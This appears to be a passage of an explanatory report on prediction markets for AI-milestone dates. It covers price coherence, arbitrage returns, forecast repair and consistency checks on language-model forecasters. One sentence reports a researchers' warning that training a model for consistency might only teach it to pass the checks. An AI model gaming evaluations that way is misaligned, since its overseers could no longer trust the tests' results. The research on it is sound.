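In a version with four bins, the market maker requires the squares of the four payouts to sum to a constant, say 100². If the bins are equally likely, each payout is 50. A trader who wants to move the forecast to 35.5% for one bin and 21.5% for each of the others changes the payouts to 68.9 and 41.8, which are proportional to the new probabilities and keep the sum of squares the same. The trader holds the difference between the new and old payouts, so they gain 18.9 if the event falls in the favoured bin and lose 8.2 otherwise.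 They have to deposit the 8.2 in advance. On a continuous timeline, an integral replaces the sum, and traders make money if the event falls where their new curve is higher than the old one.

The proposal is simplest if everyone has to draw a normal distribution (a bell curve), but that would suit AI dates poorly. A bell curve centred four years from now with a standard deviation of three years puts 9% of its probability in the past. It also can't have two peaks or assign any probability to "never". Paradigm also mentions lognormal curves, which can start at the present but would still need a separate outcome for "never". Precision is limited too, because the market maker's funds have to cover the highest point of the payout curve, which rises as the curve narrows. Paradigm describes the mechanism in detail but gives no results from a working market. Like Dudík and colleagues' design, it has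 no evidence from real trading behind it.

### Passing a bet on to neighbouring deadlines

The Manifold user who complained in 2024 about deadlines priced in the wrong order also suggested a fix that would keep the "before" answers. Suppose the prices are 20% for "before 2026", 25% for "before 2027" and 30% for "before 2028". A bet large enough to push "before 2027" to 35% would put it above "before 2028". Under the proposal, the site would spend part of that bet on "before 2028" instead, and both would end at 32%.

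| Deadline | Before the bet | Proposal | LMSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 20% | 20% | 25.6% |
| Before 2027 | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| Before 2028 | 30% | 32% | 36.5% |

The last column shows what an LMSR market would do if a trader bought "before 2027" until its probability reached 32%. Both results are coherent, but they give different probabilities for individual years. The proposal raises the chance for 2026 from 5% to 12% and cuts the chance for 2027 from 5% to zero. The LMSR keeps a 4.5% chance for 2027 because it lowers the probabilities of all periods after the deadline by the same proportion.

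A forecast that gives 2027 no chance at all is hard to defend. The proposal adjusts neighbouring prices only when a bet would put them out of order, and then just enough to restore the order. A small bet therefore affects only the deadline the trader chose, which is easier to understand. A commenter pointed out that the rule should also work in reverse, so that a bet against one deadline could lower the prices of earlier ones. Another worried that users wouldn't know what would happen when they clicked "buy", and suggested an animated graph.

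The user also wanted new deadlines to start at a price between their neighbours' instead of at 50%. With the original prices, a new July 2027 deadline might start at 27.5%. This change alone would prevent the worst opening forecasts. In June 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 market still had no rule to keep the prices of its deadlines in order.

### When traders misread the page

Traders can misunderstand a question, and a pricing formula can't detect this. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* listed individual years, with "2035+" as the last answer. One trader asked whether the answers were cumulative, so that AGI in 2025 would also make the 2026 answer correct. The creator replied that only the exact year would count, added this to the question's FAQ, and changed the title to stop people from assuming that the answers were cumulative and bidding "2035+" far too high.

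Someone who mistakenly thinks the answers are cumulative would read the last one as covering every possible date, and think it should be worth close to 100% if AGI is likely to happen at all. Under the actual rules, it pays only if AGI doesn't arrive before 2035, so a person who expects AGI soon could end up betting that it will be late.

When prices must sum to one, an error in one price distorts the others. In the four-bin example, suppose the last bin were labeled "2030+" and a confused trader pushed it from 25% to 90%. Each earlier year would fall from 25% to 3.3%, and the implied chance of the event happening before 2030 would drop from 75% to 10%. The prices would still sum to 100%, so they would look consistent. If the answers were independent, the mistake would affect only one price, and readers could tell something was wrong because the total would exceed 100%.

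Traders don't always heed warnings. The creator of the AGI question told people in capital letters not to trade until they had agreed on a definition, and later complained that traders were ignoring this. The page showed 40 traders and a trading volume of 7,218 units of play money.

The date displayed under a question's title can also mislead. Manifold's page about a new format for date questions showed "2025" there, apparently the year trading would close. Traders' prices gave a 56% chance that the format would arrive by the end of September 2024, so their median date was earlier than the year displayed. The AGI question showed "2035" in the same position. A reader who glanced at the title and the year could easily mistake the closing date for a forecast.

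## How inconsistent are market prices, and does arbitrage correct them?

AI deadline markets usually price later dates at least as high as earlier ones. When they don't, the contradiction can last, because a trader who bets against it may wait years for a small profit. Some markets prevent contradictions by design, but separate deadline contracts depend on traders to notice conflicting prices and correct them through arbitrage.

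### A guaranteed profit of 2.7% a year

Suppose that at the end of 2026, "before 2031" trades at 40 cents and "before 2036" at 30 cents. The prices are in the wrong order. A trader can buy NO on the first contract for 60 cents and YES on the second for 30, paying 90 cents in total.

| When the milestone arrives | NO on "before 2031" | YES on "before 2036" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2031 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
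| 2031–2035 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| 2036 or later, or never | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The trader gets back at least a dollar, a gain of at least 11%. The trades also push the first price down and the second up, so enough of them would remove the contradiction.

However, the guaranteed dollar may not arrive until the end of 2030, when NO on the first contract pays if the milestone still hasn't happened. Spread over four years, the gain is (1/0.9)^(1/4) − 1, or about 2.7% a year before fees.

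Only the 2.7% is certain, but the trader could do better. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2027, "before 2036" pays immediately and the trader earns the 11% in one year. If it arrives between 2031 and 2035, the trader receives a second dollar. And if other traders soon bring both prices to 35 cents, the trader can sell the two positions for 65 and 35 cents and take the profit immediately. Anyone who counts on these outcomes, however, is speculating about AI or about other traders.

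### Why even that profit may not be there

The calculation assumes that the trader can buy at the displayed prices. In a thin order book, buyers and sellers may be far apart. If the best offers are 4 cents either side of 40 and 30, the NO costs 64 cents and the YES costs 34. The pair then costs 98 cents, and the return falls to 0.5% a year. With offers 5 cents either side, the profit is zero. Cotton shows that a proportional fee has the same effect as such a gap. The quantity on offer also limits the total profit, which is $5 if only 50 contracts are available at the displayed prices.

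The trader also has to make two purchases. If only one goes through, the trader is left with an ordinary bet on AI, possibly against someone who knows more. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting with confidential information, and that bets on one OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million in a week.

Traders also risk losing all their money if the platform fails. A 1% chance of this each year cuts the expected annual return on the 90 cents from 2.7% to 1.6%. On a play-money site, the trader can't spend the profit, and may prefer to use the same funds on a bet that could double them by next month.

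Transformative AI adds a stranger problem, because a dollar may be worth less to its owner afterwards, for instance if AI has made most goods nearly free. Suppose traders value a dollar half as much after the milestone as they would without it. YES pays only after the milestone, so an event they consider 50% likely would trade at

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 33 cents

The price still rises with the probability, so this doesn't put the prices for different deadlines in the wrong order. But it makes the arbitrage less attractive, because if the milestone arrives before 2031, the trader has paid 90 cents for a dollar that they value at 50 cents.

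### How much do arbitrageurs make on Polymarket?

The best measurements of arbitrage come from Polymarket, where a public blockchain records every trade. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo and colleagues (2025) studied markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each account's trades into windows of about an hour and checked whether the trades in each window together guaranteed a profit. They estimated that these guaranteed profits totaled $39.6 million across all accounts.

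| Type of contradiction | Estimated profit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on one question don't add up to $1 | $10.6 million | 27% |
| Exclusive answers to one question don't add up to $1 | $29.0 million | 73% |
| Two related questions disagree | $95,000 | 0.2% |

A contradiction between separate deadline contracts would belong in the last row. But Saguillo and colleagues compared two questions only if they shared a topic and an end date, so they never compared "before 2027" with "before 2028". All 13 of the related pairs they confirmed were about the 2024 US election. The $95,000 is therefore almost no evidence of how often traders correct contradictions between deadline contracts.

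*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) uses a narrower definition of arbitrage and estimates a far lower total. Its estimate is $1.12 million over a longer period, and $291,424 for the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied.

They leave out the first row of the table, which explains part of the difference. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60, so the two prices should always add up to $1. Gebele and colleagues tested this on 308 million messages from one week in May 2026 and found only 20 mismatches, which they attribute to glitches in the data feed.

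For mutually exclusive answers, they count a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set within ten minutes, or used a Polymarket conversion tool within about ten seconds of buying. Saguillo and colleagues allowed an hour, and let traders leave out unlikely answers. In an hour, news can move prices, so a trader might buy one answer and then buy the others more cheaply half an hour later. The trader ends up with a guaranteed profit, but took a risk in between, and nobody could have bought the whole set at those prices at any one moment.

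The narrower figure is a better estimate of what traders earned from prices that contradicted each other at the time. It will miss some slower arbitrage, so the true amount may be higher. The top ten accounts collected about a fifth of the profits counted in the larger estimate.

### Contradictions last when the money is stuck

Polymarket's conversion tool provides some evidence on whether waiting discourages arbitrage. On a question with three exclusive answers A, B and C, a NO share on A plus a NO share on B pays $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise. A dollar plus a YES share on C is worth the same, and Polymarket will give the trader that in exchange for the two NO shares before the question resolves. The trader gets the dollar back immediately and can use it again.

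This helps when the answers' prices add up to more than 100%. When they add up to less, the trader has to buy YES on every answer and wait for the market to resolve. In a sample of order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes in which the total was high enough to trade on at a profit, and 2,098 in which it was too low.

They also examined how long 624 episodes lasted. More than half lasted almost the entire hour observed. Nearly all the episodes they could time exactly had totals that were too low, and half of those disappeared within 16 seconds. So traders seem to correct some contradictions almost immediately and leave others alone. The lopsided counts are what one would expect if locked-up money is the main obstacle, though the researchers couldn't randomly assign the conversion tool to markets.

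The tool works only for mutually exclusive answers. Deadlines overlap, so a trader who bought the pair in the worked example could not use it. Kalshi has a different system, which releases money from some combinations of contracts when part of the payout is already certain. If contracts on AI deadlines qualify, the trader could recover the guaranteed dollar at once instead of waiting four years.

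### The price of waiting

Gebele and colleagues cite a companion study that measures what traders charge for a delay. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a contract's price as

price = probability × D(t)

where D(t) is today's value of a dollar that arrives after time t. One of their examples is a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at about 96 cents. Few of the buyers can have thought there was a 4% chance of the Second Coming, but they had to lock up their money for most of a year to earn 4.2%.

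In 2013, Page and Clemen found that price errors on the exchange Intrade varied with the time left until expiry, and discussed the cost of tying up money as a cause. They couldn't easily separate that cost from real uncertainty about the events. Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the two using Polymarket contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and hadn't later reversed. For each amount of time left, they treated the highest prices as those least affected by doubt about the outcome.

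In the raw data, the gap between these near-certain contracts' prices and their payouts was about 6 cents wider for each additional year until settlement. Three versions of the discount curve, with average rates of 3.06%, 4.36% and 6.89% a year, explained between 48% and 88% of this widening. The rates could be somewhat too high, because traders may have slight doubts about even the most expensive contracts.

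All three rates are above the 2.7% in the worked example, so a trader who demanded even the lowest of them would turn the arbitrage down. The same calculation gives the largest reversal that could survive at each rate, before fees:

| Time until the earlier deadline | At 3.06% a year | At 4.36% | At 6.89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 1 year | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 6.4 points |
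| 4 years | 11.4 points | 15.7 points | 23.4 points |

The last row is a rough guide, since it extrapolates to four years from rates for mostly shorter waits. It still suggests that traders could sensibly ignore a reversal of more than ten points between distant AI deadlines, while trading on the same reversal between next spring and next summer would be an excellent investment.

Discounts also distort deadline prices that are in the right order. Suppose everyone gives an event a 1% chance of ever happening, all of it within the next year. NO on a one-year deadline has an expected payout of 99 cents, which is worth 94.9 cents today when discounted at 4.36% a year. That leaves 5.1 cents for YES. The same calculation gives YES prices of 9.1, 12.9 and 16.5 cents for deadlines two, three and four years away. A reader who took these prices as a CDF would infer a chance of about 4% in each later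 year, but the increases come entirely from interest, since nobody expects the event in those years.

When probabilities are high, discounting can reverse the order of prices based on coherent beliefs if contracts pay only at their deadlines. A 95% chance within one year would trade at 91.0 cents, and a 97% chance within two years at 89.1. Discounting can't explain such a reversal if both contracts pay as soon as the event happens, as is usual for deadline questions. Whenever the earlier contract pays, the later one pays on the same day, so it can't reasonably be worth less.

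A complete set of date bins that pays a dollar in a year is worth about 96 cents today, so prices that sum to 96 cents may reflect the delay in payment rather than inconsistent beliefs.

Platforms can reduce the discount by paying interest on locked-up money. Kalshi does this, and Polymarket pays 4% on selected long-running markets. Near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, which is consistent with this effect, although the two sites also differ in their users, fees and rules. If a platform paid interest at the market rate, the 2.7% in the worked example would come on top of a normal return, so a trader might well take it.

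### The same question on two platforms

Contradictions between platforms are harder to correct, because a trader has to hold money on both sites until the question resolves. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, used language models to match questions across ten real-money platforms. They found that about 6% of 102,275 events had an equivalent or logically related question elsewhere. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed inconsistent by 2–4% after trading costs.

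Prices can be inconsistent even in large markets. In the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket took $3.3 billion in trades and Kalshi over $1 billion, yet before election night their prices for a Trump victory differed by about 3 cents on average and at times by 7. Their contracts also had different terms, with Polymarket's depending on media organisations calling the race and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. A trader who assumed that nobody would be inaugurated unless the media had called the race for them could still arbitrage the difference, but the trade might tie up their money until January.

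Small differences in contract terms can make an apparent arbitrage risky. Kalshi's question about the highest temperature in New York uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses LaGuardia Airport. A trader who buys YES on one site and NO on the other could lose both bets.

Traders who find a real match close to resolution can earn high returns. In a simulation by Gebele and Matthes, a trader who always took the highest-yielding match and held it to resolution made about 1,200% over 800 days from 15 trades. The high annual yields came mainly from short waits, whereas a date market that resolves in 2030 requires a long wait.

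### Contradictions among AI deadlines

No systematic study of AI date markets seems to exist, and the general studies mostly do not cover them. Neither Polymarket arbitrage study compared overlapping deadlines. The cross-platform study includes questions that differ only in their deadlines, but it reports no separate results for them and leaves out play-money sites such as Manifold.

Four published sets of market prices for AGI deadlines allow a small check of consistency. Two are Kalshi prices displayed on other websites. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives prices for 28 March 2026, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives undated prices. The other two sets are from Manifold. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* lists nine separate markets with the same criteria, and *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks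 definition >95%)?* defines AGI by a score across ten kinds of cognitive ability.

| Price for AGI before | Kalshi, any company announces it (March 2026) | Kalshi, OpenAI announces it (undated) | Manifold, AGI announced (2025) | Manifold, Hendrycks definition (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | – | 4% | – |
| 2027 | – | 15% | 15% | 19% |
| 2028 | – | 26% | 25% | 26% |
| April 2028 | 51% | – | – | – |
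| July 2028 | 48% | – | – | – |
| 2029 | 56% | – | 50% | 35% |
| 2030 | 57% | 44% | 58% | 42% |
| 2031 | 62% | – | 61% | – |
| 2032 | – | – | 64% | 60% |
| 2033 | – | – | 69% | – |
| 2034 | – | – | 73% | – |
| 2035 | – | – | – | 70% |

Of the 19 pairs of neighbouring prices within columns, only one is in the wrong order. In March 2026, Kalshi's price for an announcement before April 2028 was 3 points higher than its price for one before July 2028. Buying NO on April and YES on July would have cost 97 cents and returned at least a dollar within two years. That is a return of at least 1.5% a year before fees, so it isn't surprising that nobody had made the trade. The displayed prices may also have come from trades at different times, in which case there may have been no profit to take.

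One reversal in 19 is fewer than the warnings about separate prices might suggest. But the sample is a few snapshots that happened to be available, so it isn't random, and none is from the second half of 2026. Prices can also look odd even when they are in the right order. For example, Manifold's nine markets implied a 25% probability for 2028 alone and 3% for 2030.

Comparing columns is less informative, because the prices are from different dates and the definitions differ. The two Kalshi questions are logically linked, though. If OpenAI announces AGI, then some company has announced it, so the OpenAI price should be no higher than the price for any company. The 2030 prices are consistent with this, at 44% for OpenAI and 57% for any company. Both contracts depend on what a company says. OpenAI could announce AGI when most experts disagree, or build it and call it something else, so neither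 price has to match Manifold's.

Differences in definition probably also explain much of the gap between platforms' median dates. In a 2025 comparison, *Forecasting AGI* found that Manifold put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 50%, while the median date on Metaculus was around mid-2030. Traders couldn't arbitrage that gap in any case, because Metaculus isn't a market.

### Contradictions between separately titled questions

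Comparing different questions about the same event reveals more contradictions. A snapshot of Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, taken while questions about 2025 were still open, also shows the prices of related markets. AGI before July 2026 was at 23%, but AGI before 2027 was at only 17%. If both markets used the same definition of AGI, a trader could have paid 94 units of play money for a guaranteed 100. The definitions may have differed, though, and a cautious trader would have had to read both sets of rules to find out.

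The ARC prize rewards open-source progress on an earlier version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The market "Claimed before January 2027" was at 35% and "claimed by end of 2026" was at 37%, although the titles describe the same event. The main question, which used date bins, implied a probability of about 47% for the same deadline. It also implied a nearly 100% chance that the prize would be claimed before 2030, while a separate yes/no market was at 81%.

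A missing answer could explain the last two gaps, which look like serious contradictions. The bins ended in 2050 and had no option for "never". Traders may have expected Manifold to cancel the question if nobody claimed the prize. They would then have priced the bins on the assumption that somebody would claim it. Multiplying the bin probabilities by an 80% chance of a claim turns 47% into 37% and 100% into 80%, which almost exactly matches the separate markets. If this explanation is right, a trader who tried to arbitrage the gaps would have been betting that somebody would claim the prize.

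Manifold's moderators have since made one group of questions easier to compare. According to a November 2025 note on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, the yearly AGI markets now use a single market, on the year AGI arrives, as their baseline. If the baseline resolves NO for a given year and every earlier one, the matching deadline market also resolves NO. A YES in the baseline only prompts a closer look at the details, so betting that the two markets will agree still carries some risk.

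### Bots

A program can monitor prices for contradictions continuously, and some of the most profitable accounts on Polymarket trade so often that Saguillo and colleagues describe their behaviour as bot-like. The top account made about $2 million from 4,049 trades. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes found that the median profit from using the conversion tool fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, apparently because of competition.

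These bots need to know which contracts are related, which is simple for the answers to one question but harder for questions with different titles. In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, submitted to a 2027 conference, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu had a language model read the rules of Kalshi contracts and propose links between them. Prices of linked contracts moved together slightly more than prices of similar contracts without a link. Such links could help traders find contradictions like those between separate AGI questions. The researchers excluded links within a single event, which are usually obvious from the page, so their system wouldn't look for reversals in a set of deadlines like Kalshi's.

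One Manifold user offered a bounty of 1,100 units of play money for an open-source arbitrage tool. They said the site already had some arbitrage bots, but they knew of none with public code. One person replied that they might write the tool for ten or a hundred times as much. Another had a partly working program for markets with identical terms, which accounted for fees and existing orders. They thought it needed about five more hours of work, and they wouldn't publish it for 1,000 units but would for 25,000.

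A third person argued that if a bot could remove every contradiction, Manifold should run it. Manifold already removes contradictions among answers that must sum to 100%. For separate markets, it would first have to decide which ones are really about the same question.

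## Does making forecasts consistent make them more accurate?

For any set of forecasts that contradict each other, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. However, the guaranteed improvement from repairing contradictions is often tiny, and the repaired forecasts can still be badly wrong. Separately, people and language models that contradict themselves less are often more accurate, though coherence on one kind of question only weakly predicts accuracy on another.

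### The guaranteed improvement

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving before 2031 and a 30% chance of arriving before 2036. The total score is the sum of the two forecasts' squared errors (Brier scores), and lower is better. The table compares the original pair with three ways of removing the contradiction.

| Forecasts | Arrives before 2031 | Arrives 2031–2035 | Later or never |
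|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% (original) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 35% and 35% | 0.845 | 0.545 | 0.245 |
| 40% and 40% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

If the milestone arrives before 2031, both forecasts should have been 100%. The original total squared error is then 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85, and changing both forecasts to 35% lowers it to 2 × 0.65² = 0.845. Changing both lowers the total in all three outcomes, while changing only one lowers it in two outcomes and raises it in the third. Someone who knows which number was the mistake should still correct that one, but 35% for both is the safe choice otherwise.

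De Finetti first studied such improvements, using squared error. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved that every incoherent set of forecasts can be improved in this way under any continuous proper scoring rule that adds up the scores of separate questions. They also proved that no other set of forecasts does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the argument to some scores that aren't simple sums.

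The repair works because it moves the forecast closer to every possible outcome. The forecast can be plotted as a point, with the earlier deadline's probability on the horizontal axis and the later one's on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The original forecast, (0.4, 0.3), lies just outside this triangle. Its total squared error is its squared distance from the corner for the outcome that occurs. Moving it to the nearest point of the triangle, (0.35, 0.35), brings it closer to all three corners. Predd and colleagues' proof takes the same step, but uses other measures of distance for other scoring rules.

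*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) cites a theorem from Predd and colleagues that making forecasts consistent improves their score by at least the distance they move, measured in the way that suits the scoring rule. For squared error, moving two forecasts by 0.05 each guarantees an improvement of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. In general, if the probability for an earlier deadline exceeds the probability for a later one by d, the guaranteed improvement is d²/2. Correcting the 3-point reversal in Kalshi's March 2026 prices for an AGI announcement guarantees an improvement of only 0.00045. Predd and colleagues give an example with a much larger inconsistency, 95% for an event and 55% for a broader event that includes it, and correcting that guarantees an improvement of 0.08.

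These gains are small compared with the penalty for being wrong. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the repaired forecast still scores 0.845. A forecaster who said 80% and 70%, which is just as incoherent as the original pair, would have scored 0.13. The theorem implies that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better, which is much weaker than the claim that coherent forecasters score better than incoherent ones.

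### Repairing a whole curve

With more than two deadlines, the best repair under squared error is the closest sequence of probabilities that never falls. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and it requires only averaging. Whenever a probability is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the probability before it, the method includes that probability in the average too, and continues until nothing is out of order.

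Kalshi's prices for successive deadlines were 51%, 48%, 56%, 57% and 62%. Only the first two are out of order, and averaging them gives 49.5%, 49.5%, 56%, 57% and 62%. A sequence such as 20%, 40%, 35%, 30% takes two steps. Averaging the 40% and 35% makes each 37.5%, but the final 30% is still too low, so all three become their average, 35%.

The repaired curve is flat wherever the original one fell. The repaired Kalshi numbers therefore put zero probability on an announcement between April and June 2028, which nobody trading on them is likely to believe. The guarantee covers only the questions used in the repair. If someone later used the repaired curve for a question about date bins, and the announcement came in May 2028, the log score would be infinitely bad.

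Date bins need a different repair because they have to sum to 100%. Suppose three bins have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 30%, which total 120%. The nearest coherent forecast under squared error subtracts the same 6.7 points from each. If that would make a bin negative, the bin is set to zero and the rest of the excess is subtracted equally from the others. Many people would instead divide each number by 1.2, giving 50%, 25% and 25%, which is coherent but isn't guaranteed to reduce the error. If the first bin turns out to be correct, the original forecast has a total squared error of 0.34. Subtracting equally lowers it to 0.33, but dividing raises it to 0.375.

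The same geometry gives a modest argument for averaging the forecasts of groups that disagree, which Hess and Levine treat as another case of merging contradictory probabilities. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, one framing gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years. The other reached 50% only after 34 years, which implies roughly 30% within 17 years if the hazard rate is constant. Their average is 40%. If HLMI arrives within 17 years, the two framings have squared errors of 0.25 and 0.49, or 0.37 on average, while the combined forecast has an error of 0.36. If it doesn't, the framings' average error is 0.17 and the combined forecast's is 0.16. In either case, averaging has an error 0.01 lower than the expected error from picking a framing at random, but always higher than that of the better framing.

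Under the log score, the nearest single probability is the one whose odds are the geometric mean of the original odds, instead of the ordinary average. For the original pair of deadlines, this gives 34.8% for both, so the choice of scoring rule hardly matters.

### Are coherent people better forecasters?

Repair adjusts a person's numbers to remove the contradictions between them. Researchers have also given more weight to people whose answers need less repair.

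In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments to test whether making forecasts consistent makes them more accurate. According to *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023), 58 psychology undergraduates judged four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, they gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In the first experiment, students went through all the other topics before returning to the same one. In the second, they judged the four statements one after another.

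Only one man can have been first, so the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "either". A student who doesn't know may answer 50% to all three. The nearest coherent answers are 33%, 33% and 67%, and the distance between the two sets, 0.29, measures the student's incoherence. Karvetski and colleagues turned each person's distance into a weight:

weight = ((largest distance − own distance) / largest distance)^β

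The least coherent person gets no weight, and a higher β shifts more of the weight to the most coherent people. Suppose three people have distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 and give probabilities of 20%, 30% and 70% for an event. Their simple average is 40%. With β at 1, the weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the weighted average is 24%. With β at 10, it is 20.5%, close to the first person's 20%.

Repairing and weighting the answers improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average, but that figure combines the effects of both steps. Collins and colleagues separated them by repairing everyone's answers first. They reanalysed these experiments and four others, with 2,858 participants solving statistical problems, and found that weighting could still help. But the most extreme weights sometimes made the average less accurate, and a person's coherence on one task was of limited use in predicting their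 accuracy on another.

Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, got similar results in an experiment that included real forecasts. Participants answered some questions with direct probabilities and others by judging how much more likely one event was than another. Repair improved accuracy in every case, but this is expected because the theorem guarantees an improvement under any proper score of the whole set. The benefit of weighting varied with the method and was stronger on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones.

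Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues think those studies had too few participants to detect one. The older measure of coherence also let errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a person whose probabilities summed to 80% on one question and 120% on the next could look perfectly coherent.

Coherence can indicate accuracy because people who know the answer rarely contradict themselves. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first to walk on the Moon will give coherent answers of 100%, 0% and 100% without thinking about probability. Nobody knows the date of HLMI in that way, so the link could be much weaker for AI milestones. But the link also extends to forecasts. Earlier studies found that giving more weight to coherent forecasters improved group forecasts of sports results, economic figures and US presidential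 elections, and superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of coherence.

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures coherence separately from any particular forecast. This could be useful for AI surveys, which have few outcomes to judge people by, but evidence suggests that coherence carries over only partly from one task to another.

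ESPAI already uses a crude form of coherence weighting, because it deletes answers in which the probability falls over time and gives all the others full weight. This affects only 3% of answers, so it can't do much to separate good forecasters from bad ones. A useful check would have to be hard enough for many respondents to fail.

### Consistency tests on language models

Language models make it easier to study harder consistency checks, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions in separate conversations. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most both with and without written reasoning. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles, all of which had answers by the end of August 2024. From these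 they built sets of logically related questions for ten checks.

They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker that used the log score and whose starting prices were the model's probabilities. Repairing the contradiction guarantees an improvement in log score of the same size. A set of answers failed if the profit was 0.01 or more. The pair of 40% and 30% gives a profit of 0.011, so it would narrowly fail.

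Comparing each model's consistency with its average Brier score then showed whether the more consistent models were more accurate. In the table, 1 would mean a perfect relationship between consistency and accuracy, and a negative number means that more consistent models were less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
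| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A and "not A" sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is within the limits that A and B set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the second row covers the rule for deadlines, since "before 2031" implies "before 2036". This check is a mediocre guide to accuracy. The check on conditional probabilities did far better, perhaps because it requires a model to account for how two events are connected.

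These correlations come from only about a dozen combinations of model and prompt. Stronger models may also be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. But general ability doesn't seem to fully explain the correlations, since errors on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38.

### Why repairing the models didn't reliably help

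If consistent models are more accurate, one might hope to improve a model by removing its contradictions. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their program generated related questions, asked the model for all the probabilities, found the nearest coherent set and kept the repaired answer to the original question. It could then repeat the process, using repaired answers as the new starting point. After four rounds, the results on news questions were:

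| Check used for the repair | Contradiction on that check, before | After | Brier score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.185 | 0.201 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| Forecasts with and without related evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.185 | 0.173 |

All three repairs reduced the contradictions they targeted, but the first made the forecasts less accurate. It also roughly doubled the contradictions on the conditional-probability check, from 0.062 to 0.131. The other two improved accuracy slightly. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks they hadn't used.

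This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the total error across a whole set of related questions, because the program kept only one answer from each set. Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, and the event happens. The repaired answers are 65% and 35%. Total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.245, but the error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.12. If models are generally worse at negated questions than at the originals, averaging the two will make the answers to the originals worse. That may be what happened here, though the experiment didn't test it.

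A model could also become consistent without learning anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites, rewordings and related evidence. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that training a model to be consistent might just teach it to pass the checks.

### More connections, more contradictions

Andrews and Sarkar ran a larger test on newer models, including versions of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5. They gave each of 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns, for 100 pairs of stock and date between August and December 2025. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, each in a separate session. The events covered each range and every combination of ranges.

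The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The pair of 40% and 30% scores 0.05, so the worst model's average contradiction was about four times as large. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). The actual returns may have been in some models' training data, which would make their accuracy look better than it was.

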